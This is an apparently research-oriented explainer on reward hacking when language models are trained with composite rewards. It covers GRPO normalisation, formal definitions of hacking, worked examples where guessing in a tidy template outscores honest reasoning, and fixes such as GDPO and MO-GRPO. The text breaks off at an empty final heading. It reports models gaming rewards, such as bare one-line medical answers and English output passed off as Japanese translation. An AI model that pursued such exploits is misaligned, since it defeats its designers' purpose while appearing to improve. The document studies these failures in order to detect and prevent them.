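# Reward hacking under composite reward functions in language-model reasoning training, and how to detect it

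## What composite rewards are and what counts as hacking them

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises a machine-learning system's training score without serving its designers' purpose. A composite reward is a training score that combines several components, such as correctness, layout and length, usually as a weighted sum. Developers use these scores to train large language models to reason through a problem before answering it. Because the components measure different things, a model can gain points on some of them, or meet the literal criteria for all of them, without reasoning any better.

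A medical exam question describes a 35-year-old man who has had itchy, watery eyes for a week and asks the model to choose a treatment from a list. The model is instructed to reason inside one pair of tags, then give a letter inside another. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) shows a response that gives the letter B after a single sentence of reasoning: "The most appropriate treatment for the patient's symptoms is Ketotifen eye drops." *Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had already reported this behaviour in a three-billion-parameter model trained on such questions. Its reward rule gave −1 to a response with the wrong layout, 0 to a well-formed response with the wrong letter, and 1 to a well-formed response with the right letter. If B is correct, the one-sentence response earns 1 under this rule, the same as a response that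 carefully compares all the options.

### The training loop

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the prompt and the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, with a reward that typically arrives only when the response ends.

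Each round of training starts with a prompt, such as a maths problem. The training program samples several complete responses, called rollouts, from the model, and a scoring function gives each one a number. A formula converts these numbers into advantages, which determine how strongly the update to the model's parameters makes each rollout more or less likely. The next round samples from the updated model.

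Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of the two algorithms that dominate current practice, computes the advantage by comparing rollouts for the same prompt. For rollout i with reward rᵢ,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works through a group of four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.41, so the advantages come to roughly 0.90, −1.51, −0.30 and 0.90. The two correct solutions become more likely, the wrong one much less likely, and the half-right one slightly less likely, because half marks fall below this group's average. If all four had earned the same reward, every numerator would be zero and the comparison would favour none of them.

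The other dominant algorithm is the older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Zhang and colleagues used for their medical model. It trains a second network to predict the expected reward and compares each rollout's reward with that prediction. Both algorithms limit how much a single update can change the model, and both commonly include a penalty for drifting from a reference copy.

None of this machinery accounts for how a rollout earned its reward. If one rollout in a group of sixteen scores 1 and the rest score 0, the formula gives the successful one an advantage of about 3.9, whether it used sound reasoning or a trick. Training can therefore strongly reinforce a rare trick the first time it appears.

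### From one reward to several

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier checks each answer and returns the reward. Zhang and colleagues credit the term to Lambert and colleagues (2024). The verifier replaces a reward model, a neural network that learns to score responses, often from human preferences.

The best-known recipe comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). The paper's first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained on the sum of two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer to a maths problem matched the known solution, or on how a program performed against test cases. The format reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning inside designated tags. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 16 responses to each of 32 questions, for a total of more than five million scored responses. The model's accuracy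 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek's two-part reward is a sum, so a wrong answer in the correct format still earns the format points. Zhang and colleagues' medical reward gave such an answer nothing, because it required correct format before awarding any points.

The general form of such a sum is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

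where each r is a component and each w is a weight that the designers choose. A component can also be a penalty, with a minus sign. Tarek and Beheshti's own reward, for instance, takes a weighted score for the right answer and subtracts one weighted penalty for giving the answer away in place of reasoning and another for too much text before the reasoning tags. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a fuller mixture for reasoning tasks, with rewards for the answer, the steps and the format, and costs for unsafe content and length. Yang and colleagues find that fixed weighted sums are the usual way to balance several objectives.

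One good reason to reward more than correctness is that correctness is a sparse signal on hard problems. Yang and colleagues point out that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning, and when every rollout in a group fails, there are no differences in reward to learn from. Credit for sound intermediate steps provides some of the missing signal. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that learned scorers help in the same way, and add that verifiers generally need problems with known answers. For writing, advice or open-ended explanation, designers often have no exact check, so they use a reward model or a second language model as judge.

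Developers also add reward components to make output easier to read. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning, which made the reasoning hard to follow even when the answer was correct. For the successor model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a third component, the proportion of words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, mathematics scores held roughly steady and coding scores fell slightly, which DeepSeek accepted in exchange for readable output. Length terms are meant to save computing time, which increases with every extra token.

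Composite rewards have gained more terms as language models have moved from answering questions to using tools. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes an agent's reward with five terms, which cover correctness, grounding, cost, redundancy and the validity of the agent's actions. This reward produced better behaviour than correctness alone, but it also let the model make up for wrong answers with easier points from the other terms. Yang and colleagues observe more generally that each added component gives the model something new to exploit.

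### What counts as hacking

Training optimises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the intended objective, which designers can seldom write down in full. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes reward hacking as finding an easy solution that formally maximises the written objective but violates its spirit. In the paper's running example, an office-cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing no messes, so it shuts its eyes. In another version, the designers notice that a robot that cleans well uses a lot of bleach, so they reward bleach use, and the robot pours bleach down the drain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

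Amodei and colleagues also suggested that a combination of several rewards might be harder to hack. They meant several measurements of the same objective, combined by an average or a minimum, so that a trick would have to work on all of them at once. They warned that some bad behaviours might still affect all the rewards together. The later record of composite rewards seems to conflict with their suggestion, but the components of a typical reasoning reward measure different things; a format check, for example, does not test whether the answer is right.

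Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, broadened the idea to include any behavior that meets the letter of a stated goal while defeating its purpose, as when a student copies homework to get a good mark. Reward hacking is the form this takes in reinforcement learning. The roughly 60 cases they had collected included a boat-racing game with an early reward similar to today's composite rewards. The intended goal was to finish the race quickly, but the designers also gave points for hitting green blocks along the course to encourage progress, and the trained boat went round in circles hitting the same blocks. Krakovna and colleagues blamed the specification rather than the learning algorithm, which had done its job. A better algorithm might find still stranger loopholes.

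*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) later tried to make the definition exact. It calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the first and lowers the second. Suppose a house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and cleaning each room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone (true value 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2). A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the policy can only pick a fixed set of rooms, because it never scores one set above another with a higher true value. It becomes hackable if the policy can act at random with any probabilities. The paper proves that two rewards are then always hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

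Almost any practical proxy is hackable, so a designer learns little about whether a particular training run went wrong from knowing that its proxy is hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a test for whether hacking occurred. First, the proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as the model before training. This rules out scores that were never sensible stand-ins. Second, optimising the proxy must leave the true reward lower than the base policy's, not merely lower than hoped.

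This criterion is clear but arguably too lenient for composite rewards. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) describes a medical search agent whose reward added a small format score to a correctness score. The format score rose steadily while the correctness score fluctuated with no clear upward trend. The paper calls this a classic case of reward hacking, and most practitioners would probably agree, but a failure to improve doesn't meet a criterion that requires correctness to fall below its starting point.

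Average correctness can improve while exploits spread, so monitoring it alone can miss them. Suppose a verifier accepts 50% of responses early in training, and a tenth of those are exploits. Later it accepts 80%, and a quarter of those are exploits. Truly correct responses have risen from 45% to 60% of the total, and accepted exploits from 5% to 20%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives the general condition for hacking in Skalse's sense, where the verifier's reward rises while true correctness falls. At some point in training, the growing share of exploits must reduce correctness by more than rising acceptance increases it.

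*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, uses a broader definition that suits these cases better. Under this definition, a policy hacks its reward when it improves the measured objective by exploiting omissions or artefacts instead of improving the intended outcome. The intended outcome may get worse, stay the same or, in other responses from the same model, get better. Applying this definition takes more than comparing two averages, because someone has to judge how the policy raised its score.

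### Failure, overfitting and narrow gains

Many bad results involve no hacking. A response that compares all the eye treatments, gets one drug's effect wrong and ends in the letter A has failed without hacking the reward, because it earns 0 and the designers would not have wanted it to earn more. Amodei and colleagues distinguished a wrong objective, which causes harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data, from a correct objective given to a system with poor training data or too little capacity.

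Overfitting is harder to separate from hacking. An overfitted model does well on its training questions and worse on new ones because it has absorbed peculiarities of the training set. Zhang and colleagues suspected something similar in a comparison model trained on the same medical questions by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the correct answers. It roughly matched their reinforcement-learning model on unseen questions from the same exam but fell about 8 percentage points behind on health questions from another benchmark. Overfitting and hacking overlap, since a model that memorises answers also collects reward without learning the task, but they call for different checks. New questions expose overfitting, but an exploit can work just as well on them if the same scorer marks them, so exposing it takes a different scorer.

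*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) places goal misgeneralization alongside reward hacking. In goal misgeneralization, a deployed system pursues goals that conflict with those its training objective encoded, so the reward may not be at fault.

A real gain on a narrow task is not reward hacking. DeepSeek-R1-Zero became much better at mathematics and programming, which it was rewarded for, but remained limited at writing and open-ended questions. Competition results outside training confirmed the improvement. By contrast, when DeepSeek trained with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. The company therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's second reinforcement-learning stage.

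A training run can produce a real improvement and still contain reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues' medical model beat the fine-tuned model it was compared with by 8 points on unfamiliar questions, but it still took shortcuts in some responses at the end of training.

Whether a response is a hack depends on what the designers wanted, and Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to distinguish an exploit from a welcome new solution. Like an exploit, AlphaGo's Move 37, which astonished human Go experts, was something nobody had specified. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that researchers state the rule by which they classify exploits and check whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. For the eye-drops response, the rule has to specify what the reasoning was for. The response is acceptable if the designer wanted only the right letter, but not if the designer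 wanted reasoning that a doctor could check, because it contains none.

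## How a weighted sum creates loopholes

A composite reward adds its components into a single total, where a point for a tidy layout counts as much as a point for a right answer. A model can therefore increase its total reward while becoming less accurate, as long as it gains more points on other components than it loses on correctness.

### Trading accuracy for format and brevity

Suppose a developer trains a model on hard multiple-choice questions with four options, using the reward

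R = 1.0 × correctness + 0.3 × format + 0.2 × brevity

where each component runs from 0 to 1. The table compares two ways of responding, with invented scores. One is honest reasoning, which on these questions is often wrong and sometimes untidy. The other is to pick a letter at random and put it in a perfect, short template.

| Component | Weight | Honest reasoning | Guessing | Effect on reward of switching to guessing |
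|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.0 | 30% | 25% | −0.05 |
| Format | 0.3 | 80% | 100% | +0.06 |
| Brevity | 0.2 | 50% | 100% | +0.10 |
| Total reward | | 0.64 | 0.75 | +0.11 |

Guessing earns 0.11 more total reward, although correctness has twice the weight of the other two components combined. Each component changes the total by its weight multiplied by the change in its score, and guessing lowers accuracy by only 5 points while raising format by 20 and brevity by 50. Either gain alone would offset the loss. A developer who watched only the total would see it rise from 0.64 to 0.75 and might mistake that for progress.

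In general, a switch from one way of responding to another is a hack if

w₁Δr₁ + w₂Δr₂ + … + wₙΔrₙ > 0 while ΔV ≤ 0

where each Δr is the change in a component's average score and ΔV is the change in what the designers actually want. If they want only correct answers, the condition holds whenever the weighted gains on the other components exceed the weighted loss on correctness, here 0.16 against 0.05. If they also want reasoning that a reader can check, guessing would be a hack even if it cost no accuracy.

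A larger weight on correctness can make honest reasoning score higher than guessing, but the weight needed depends on the difficulty of the questions. In this example it would have to exceed 3.2. Where honest reasoning is right 26% of the time, it would have to exceed 16, and where honest reasoning does no better than chance, no weight is large enough. With the original weights and the other scores unchanged, honest reasoning earns the higher reward whenever its accuracy is above 41%. The same reward can therefore favour reasoning on the easier questions in a training set and guessing on the harder ones.

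### Penalties as prices

A penalty is another term in the sum, so gains in other terms can outweigh it. If the developer subtracts a penalty from every response without reasoning, guessing still scores higher until the penalty reaches 0.11. A penalty of 0.2 is enough if the check catches every guess, since it cuts the guesser's score to 0.55. If the check catches only half of the guesses, the average penalty is 0.10, and guessing still wins by 0.65 to 0.64. The penalties in the medical reward described earlier can be outweighed in the same way.

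Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies in four simulated environments on rewards that were deliberately slightly wrong, including some with penalties that were too light. In a traffic simulation, penalising lane changes too lightly lowered the true reward, but penalising acceleration too lightly did not. A behaviour that is penalised too lightly does damage only if it helps the policy to earn more from other parts of the reward.

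Length terms vary in severity. Yang and colleagues describe DAPO, a training method whose penalty grows as a response runs further past a threshold, and ThinkPrune, which gives zero reward to any response over a fixed limit. ThinkPrune's rule is closer to a ban because no other component can make up the loss, but it has no effect on a response that would have earned zero anyway. A real ban makes the behaviour impossible, as when the decoding software blocks every token that would break a required format. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that someone still has to specify such constraints correctly.

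### Why a bonus on the final output has no guarantee

One kind of bonus provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning. Their method gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can express how promising the state looks. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

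F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. Nearly all language-model training sets it to 1. A policy then earns points for entering a promising state and loses them again on leaving. The racing boat that circled to hit the same blocks would have gained nothing from each lap under such a scheme.

The converse also holds. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the theorem that, apart from a simple rescaling of the reward, only transition bonuses of this form preserve the best policies in every environment. Other bonuses may be harmless in a particular task, but that has to be shown for that task.

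The guarantee has a condition that matters a great deal for language models. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the shaping rewards over an episode that stops after N steps. Almost everything cancels, which leaves

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, but the final potential Φ(s_N) depends on where the policy ends up, so it can change which policy is best. In Grześ's example, one final state has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 1, the shaped rewards for entering them are 1,000 and 110, so the worse state gets the higher shaped reward. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends fixes this.

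A language model's state includes all the text so far, so different responses end in different states. Suppose a designer uses the format and brevity scores as a potential and keeps its value in the final state. The shaping rewards then add up to the finished response's format and brevity points, so the total reward is the original weighted sum again and guessing still wins by 0.11. If the designer sets the final potential to zero, the shaping rewards add up to the same constant for every response to a prompt, and honest reasoning beats guessing by 0.30 to 0.25.

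Potential-based shaping can help only where the algorithm assigns credit to individual steps. If a bonus given once per response differs between responses to the same prompt, it lacks shaping's guarantee of preserving the optimal policy. If it is the same for all of them, GRPO subtracts it along with the group mean, so it has no effect.

Recent work on language models has not always met this condition. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) presents a policy-invariance theorem for a bonus on the quality of a model's thinking. Over a complete response, its shaping terms reduce to the bonus on the final text, the term that Grześ showed can change the best policy. The proof in *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, does require a final potential of zero. Its bonus depends on whether a tool call makes the model's answer at that point more likely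 to be right. The paper still calls this a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end guarantee, because in practice it applies the bonus to whole trajectories within GRPO. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that awarding a milestone bonus only once prevents a policy from collecting it repeatedly but can still change which trajectories score highest.

### How rarely an imperfect reward is safe

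The house-cleaning example of Skalse and colleagues also shows how wrong weights can make a reward hackable. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, and the proxy gives 1 point for each room cleaned. If the robot cleans each room fully or not at all, this proxy is safe, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy gives more points for cleaning the attic and bedroom (2) than for cleaning only the kitchen (1), even though the kitchen is worth more to the owner (3 versus 2.5).

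Most of the safe cases stop being safe once the robot can act randomly, including the earlier one in which all three rooms are worth 1 and the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic 40% of the time, scores 0.4 on the proxy and 1.4 on the true reward. Language models also choose their tokens at random, with probabilities that training can adjust by small amounts.

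The general proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a sum, over all situations and actions, of the reward for each multiplied by how often the policy meets it. If a policy can shift those frequencies slightly in any direction, two rewards that rank policies differently must conflict on some pair of policies. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a set of policies with some volume, meaning room to vary in every direction. It still applies when the set is limited to policies that nearly maximise the reward, or to policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets have volume.

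For a finite list of policies, however, every true reward has some non-constant proxy that ranks the policies differently and is still unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit frequencies do not all lie on one line. The theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, and the designer's proxy may still be hackable.

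### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the effect of a reward that omits things people value. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The reward includes only some of these attributes. If optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because any resources still spent on it could have been used to raise the reward.

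One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, and people value the sum of the four. The best outcome for people is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the reward counts only revenue and engagement, and the other two attributes cannot fall below zero, maximizing the reward gives about 7.1 for each of the first two and zero for the others, for a total of about 14.1.

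The stronger result is that optimising an incomplete reward eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level. This requires two further assumptions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, as happens when each attribute has diminishing returns. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the reward must be able to fall far enough.

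The reward for multiple-choice questions omits the soundness of the reasoning, and the brevity term penalizes every sentence of reasoning. This is close to the situation in the theorem's model. But the attributes of a response do not always compete. Good reasoning often raises accuracy, and a language model can learn to use the right tags without giving up anything else. The theorem is therefore a reason to worry more about omitting attributes that take tokens or effort to produce than about omissions in general.

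### Wrong weights, wrong concepts, wrong scope

Pan and colleagues sorted faulty rewards into three types, which the multiple-choice reward can illustrate. A reward has the wrong weights if its components are right but their relative importance is not, for example if 0.3 for format is too much. It has the wrong concept if a component measures something other than what the designers intended, such as token count instead of efficient thinking. It has the wrong scope if it covers only part of the relevant behaviour, for example by checking the final letter and ignoring the steps.

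Five of their nine faulty rewards lowered the true reward: one of the four with wrong weights, three of the four with wrong concepts, and the only one with the wrong scope. Nine cases are too few to rank the types of error, but they suggest that adjusting weights will often miss the real fault. A faulty reward can also appear harmless in one test and cause harm in another. An Atari game reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement caused no drop when the researchers varied the size of the model, but longer training on it eventually lowered the true reward.

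In one simulation, cars had to merge onto a highway, and models were rewarded for high average speed instead of short commutes. Small models let the car they controlled merge, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept highway traffic moving quickly and left the car's passengers stuck. Behaviour changed this abruptly as models grew in four of the nine cases, so a designer who had tested only the small models would have had little warning.

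### Why correlation is not enough

Designers might hope that a reward is safe if it tracks the true objective closely. Pan and colleagues found hacking even where the two were strongly and positively correlated. Laidlaw and colleagues explain why. Their test for hacking measures correlation on the behaviour of a base policy, and training then moves away from that behaviour. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

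where r is the correlation, both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, and χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base. The result assumes that the new policy does nothing the base policy never does.

Suppose the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.8, and a trick appears in 1% of the base model's responses. If training moves the model entirely to the trick, χ² is 99, and the proxy would have to rise by about 6 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any true improvement. With a smaller gain, the correlation no longer guarantees improvement, though this does not prove that hacking has occurred.

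In all five environments tested, including one with a language model trained on a learned reward, optimising the proxy without a penalty left the true reward below that of the base policy. The language model's score fell from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty, but rose from 16.37 to 16.94 with a penalty on χ².

### Which policies training can reach

These theorems cover all possible policies, but training visits only a few, so they may overstate the practical risk. Skalse and colleagues partly accept this objection. They note that many conflicts between two rewards are harmless because they involve elaborate, valuable behaviour with a low proxy score, which training would be unlikely to find.

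The theorem applies only to sets of policies with volume, and the policies a real network can represent don't form such a set. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a prompt has about 16 billion possible two-token continuations, and each needs its own probabilities for the next token. Even a network with billions of parameters cannot adjust all of these independently. Skalse and colleagues show that only some infinite sets without volume allow safe proxies, so their theorem doesn't settle whether one exists for an actual language model.

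But training can reach an exploit without exploring anything like the set of all policies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that is rare in the base model can become common merely because training keeps the responses with high scores. In DeepSeek's training run, a trick that appears in 1% of responses would show up in about five of the 32 groups in each step, and one that appears once in 100,000 responses would show up about fifty times over the whole run.

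The multiple-choice example requires only two ways of responding that are both easy to produce, not a theorem about all policies. Honest reasoning could catch up with guessing, which scores 0.75. If the model learned to use the format perfectly while reasoning, it would score 0.70, and another five points of accuracy would close the gap. Whether it gets there depends on what it learns first, and a short template is probably easier to learn than better reasoning. The sceptic is right that the theorems cannot predict the result of a particular run, but they do shift the burden of proof to the designer, who can't assume that an imperfect reward is safe just because no one has found an exploit.

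### When another component helps

Adding a component with weight w changes an exploit's lead over honest responses by w times the exploit's score on that component minus the honest score, so the lead shrinks only if the exploit scores lower. Suppose the developer adds a check on the soundness of the reasoning, on which honest responses average 70% and bare guesses score 0%. Any weight above about 0.16 then puts honest reasoning ahead. If adding a few stock phrases raises a guess's score to 60% without lowering its brevity score, the weight must exceed 1.1. If the phrases raise it to 80%, the new component increases the exploit's lead at every positive weight.

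Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a reward initially improves outcomes if it covers the attributes that people currently value most relative to the resources they use. The proof assumes that the system sacrifices an attribute missing from the reward only when doing so helps one that is included. The improvement holds only near the starting point, because priorities change as some attributes become plentiful and others scarce, and the designers then have to revise the reward. For example, a format term may be useful while the model often omits the required tags, but it no longer distinguishes good responses from bad ones once every response has them.

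The same component can also discourage one exploit and encourage another. A brevity term lowers the score of an answer padded with filler but raises the score of a bare guess, so whether it helps depends on which of the two the model is more likely to learn.

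## How group normalisation changes the weights

Under GRPO, the effective weights of the components in a composite reward differ from the ones the designer set. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the total rewards in its group, so a component's effect depends on how much the other components vary between the same rollouts. The same bonus can have ten times as much effect on one question as on another.

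### How a bonus of 0.1 acts like 1.0

Suppose the right answer earns 1.0 and the right format earns 0.1. The model makes four attempts at a question too hard for it. All four answers are wrong, but two have the right format, so the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. The mean and population standard deviation are both 0.05, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the format bonus were 1.0, the mean and standard deviation would both be 0.5 and the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight.

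On an easier question, the four attempts might cover every combination of right and wrong answers with right and wrong formats. The rewards are then 1.1, 1.0, 0.1 and 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.50. The right format raises a response's advantage by 0.2 and the right answer raises it by 2.0, which is the 1-to-10 ratio that the designer chose. As Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) explain in *CorrGRPO*, dividing by the standard deviation scales every reward difference within a group by the same factor, so it preserves the relative weights there, but the factor changes from group to group.

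The distortion appears when training adds the groups together. If half the questions in a batch are like the first and half like the second, the right format raises the advantage by 1.1 on average and the right answer by 1.0, although the format has a tenth of the weight. When the model always fails or always solves a problem, the side components supply the whole reward signal. This may do little harm if the side component is a format that the model has to learn anyway. A brevity term is more worrying, because the model then learns to write less from the unsolved problems, which probably need the most reasoning.

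Capping a side component does not stop group normalisation from amplifying it. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, trained a small model on 30 competition problems without giving it the answers. A response earned +1 if it agreed with the majority answer and −1 if it did not, and a side score based on the model's own token probabilities raised or lowered this by at most 0.05. A response that agreed with the majority therefore always earned more than one that did not. But when every response in a group agreed, only the side score differed between them, so it supplied the whole reward signal, and normalisation approximately cancelled the coefficient that kept it small.

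*GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct answer can even lose probability when side rewards are added to the sum. Suppose that in a group of sixteen responses, fourteen are right and well formatted, one is right but badly formatted, and one is wrong. With the weights above, the mean reward is 1.025, so the correct but badly formatted response, which earns 1.0, has a negative advantage.

### Normalising each component separately

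*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) describes the problem as a loss of information. In its example, two rollouts are each scored on two components worth 0 or 1, so each rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2. The totals (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all yield advantages of (−0.7071, 0.7071) with the sample standard deviation, which the paper uses, or (−1, 1) with the population version. With only two rollouts, the advantages show which one scored higher but not by how much. If one rollout fails both criteria, the other gets the same advantage whether it satisfies one criterion or both.

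Their alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), changes the order of operations:

1. For each component, subtract the group's mean score and divide by the group's standard deviation on that component. A component on which all the rollouts tie contributes nothing.
2. Multiply each result by the component's weight.
3. Add the weighted results for each rollout.
4. Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation over the whole batch, which stops the advantages from growing as designers add components.

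Before GDPO's batch step, the totals (0, 1) still give ±0.7071, but (0, 2) now gives ±1.4142. GDPO still cannot distinguish some mixtures. With equal weights, for example, it finds no difference between three rollouts that score 1, 1 and 0 on one component and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, because the two normalised components are exact opposites and cancel. Liu and colleagues suggest that it would find a difference in this case.

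GDPO fixes the format example because it applies the weight after the division. The four wrong answers get 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 before the batch step. This works only if the designer keeps the 0.1 as a separate weight. If the format check returns 0.1 instead of 1, the first step rescales its scores to ±1, and format counts as much as correctness.

### How well GDPO works

Liu and colleagues first trained two Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. They averaged results over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use. With GRPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 30.2% accuracy and formatted 76.3% of its outputs correctly. With GDPO, those figures were 32.8% and 80.7%. The 3-billion-parameter model gained less from GDPO, with accuracy rising from 39.2% to 40.9% and correctly formatted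 outputs from 81.6% to 82.2%.

In mathematics, they rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. The table gives their results on AIME.

| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy with GRPO | Accuracy with GDPO | Over length limit with GRPO | Over length limit with GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
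| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for every model, but every model ended less accurate than it began. Before training, 71% to 92% of their responses exceeded the length limit, so the models may have lost accuracy because their answers became much shorter. On four other mathematics benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate in seven of twelve comparisons and GRPO in four, with one tie.

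The programming experiments used the 7B model, with one reward for the share of tests its code passed and another based on length. Training with GDPO led the model to pass 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more tests than training with GRPO on four benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were almost equal, but programs from the GDPO-trained model crashed or failed to compile less often on all four.

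Other groups have had mixed results with GDPO. Hu and colleagues found almost no difference in average coding accuracy between GDPO and GRPO at three model sizes, and a 1.6-point lead for GDPO at a fourth. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) found that GDPO cut Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy in mathematics from 25.8% to 13.4%, while 97.8% of responses met the length limit. Ordinary summing raised accuracy to 39.0%. In their tool-use tests, however, GDPO was more accurate than summing.

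Jiang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so their poor result for a competitor deserves some caution. They also tested a version that normalises each component separately but omits the batch step, and it reached 38.8%. This suggests that the batch step, or their implementation of it, caused the collapse. However, some of Liu and colleagues' own runs failed to converge without the batch step.

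### When one component varies more than another

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, had already proposed separate normalisation for a related reason. When GRPO adds components together, the ones whose scores vary most have the most influence on the advantage. If the components are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between component i and the advantage is

σᵢ / σ

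where σᵢ is the component's standard deviation and σ is that of the total. For two components with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so training almost ignores the first one.

MO-GRPO divides each component by its own standard deviation within the group and adds the results with equal weights. Each of K uncorrelated components then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 when there are two. Rescaling a component does not change the advantage, which helps when a designer combines learned scorers with arbitrary units.

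The first test was a bandit problem, in which a policy repeatedly chooses among options with random payouts, with 50 options and three rewards. The rewards depended on the same underlying value for each option, but their noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The second reward also fell as the first rose. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three.

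The translation tests produced a clearer hack. Ichihara and colleagues rewarded English-to-Japanese translations for accuracy, scored by the BLEURT model, and for readability, scored by a formula for Japanese text. A Llama model trained with GRPO learned to answer in simple English. One such answer scored 0.99 for readability, although it contained no Japanese. Across the test set, GRPO raised the model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. The MO-GRPO model scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, rated the GRPO model's translations better than the original model's in 36% of comparisons, and the MO-GRPO model's better than the original's in 69%.

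The third test used AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with a learned quality score and a reward for staying close to a reference length. The quality scorer tends to favour long answers, so the two rewards conflict. GRPO raised a Qwen model's quality score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. With MO-GRPO, the scores were 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues regard staying close to the original model as the best behaviour here. The scores would also have changed little if the two rewards had cancelled each other and the model had learned very little.

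### Removing the standard deviation

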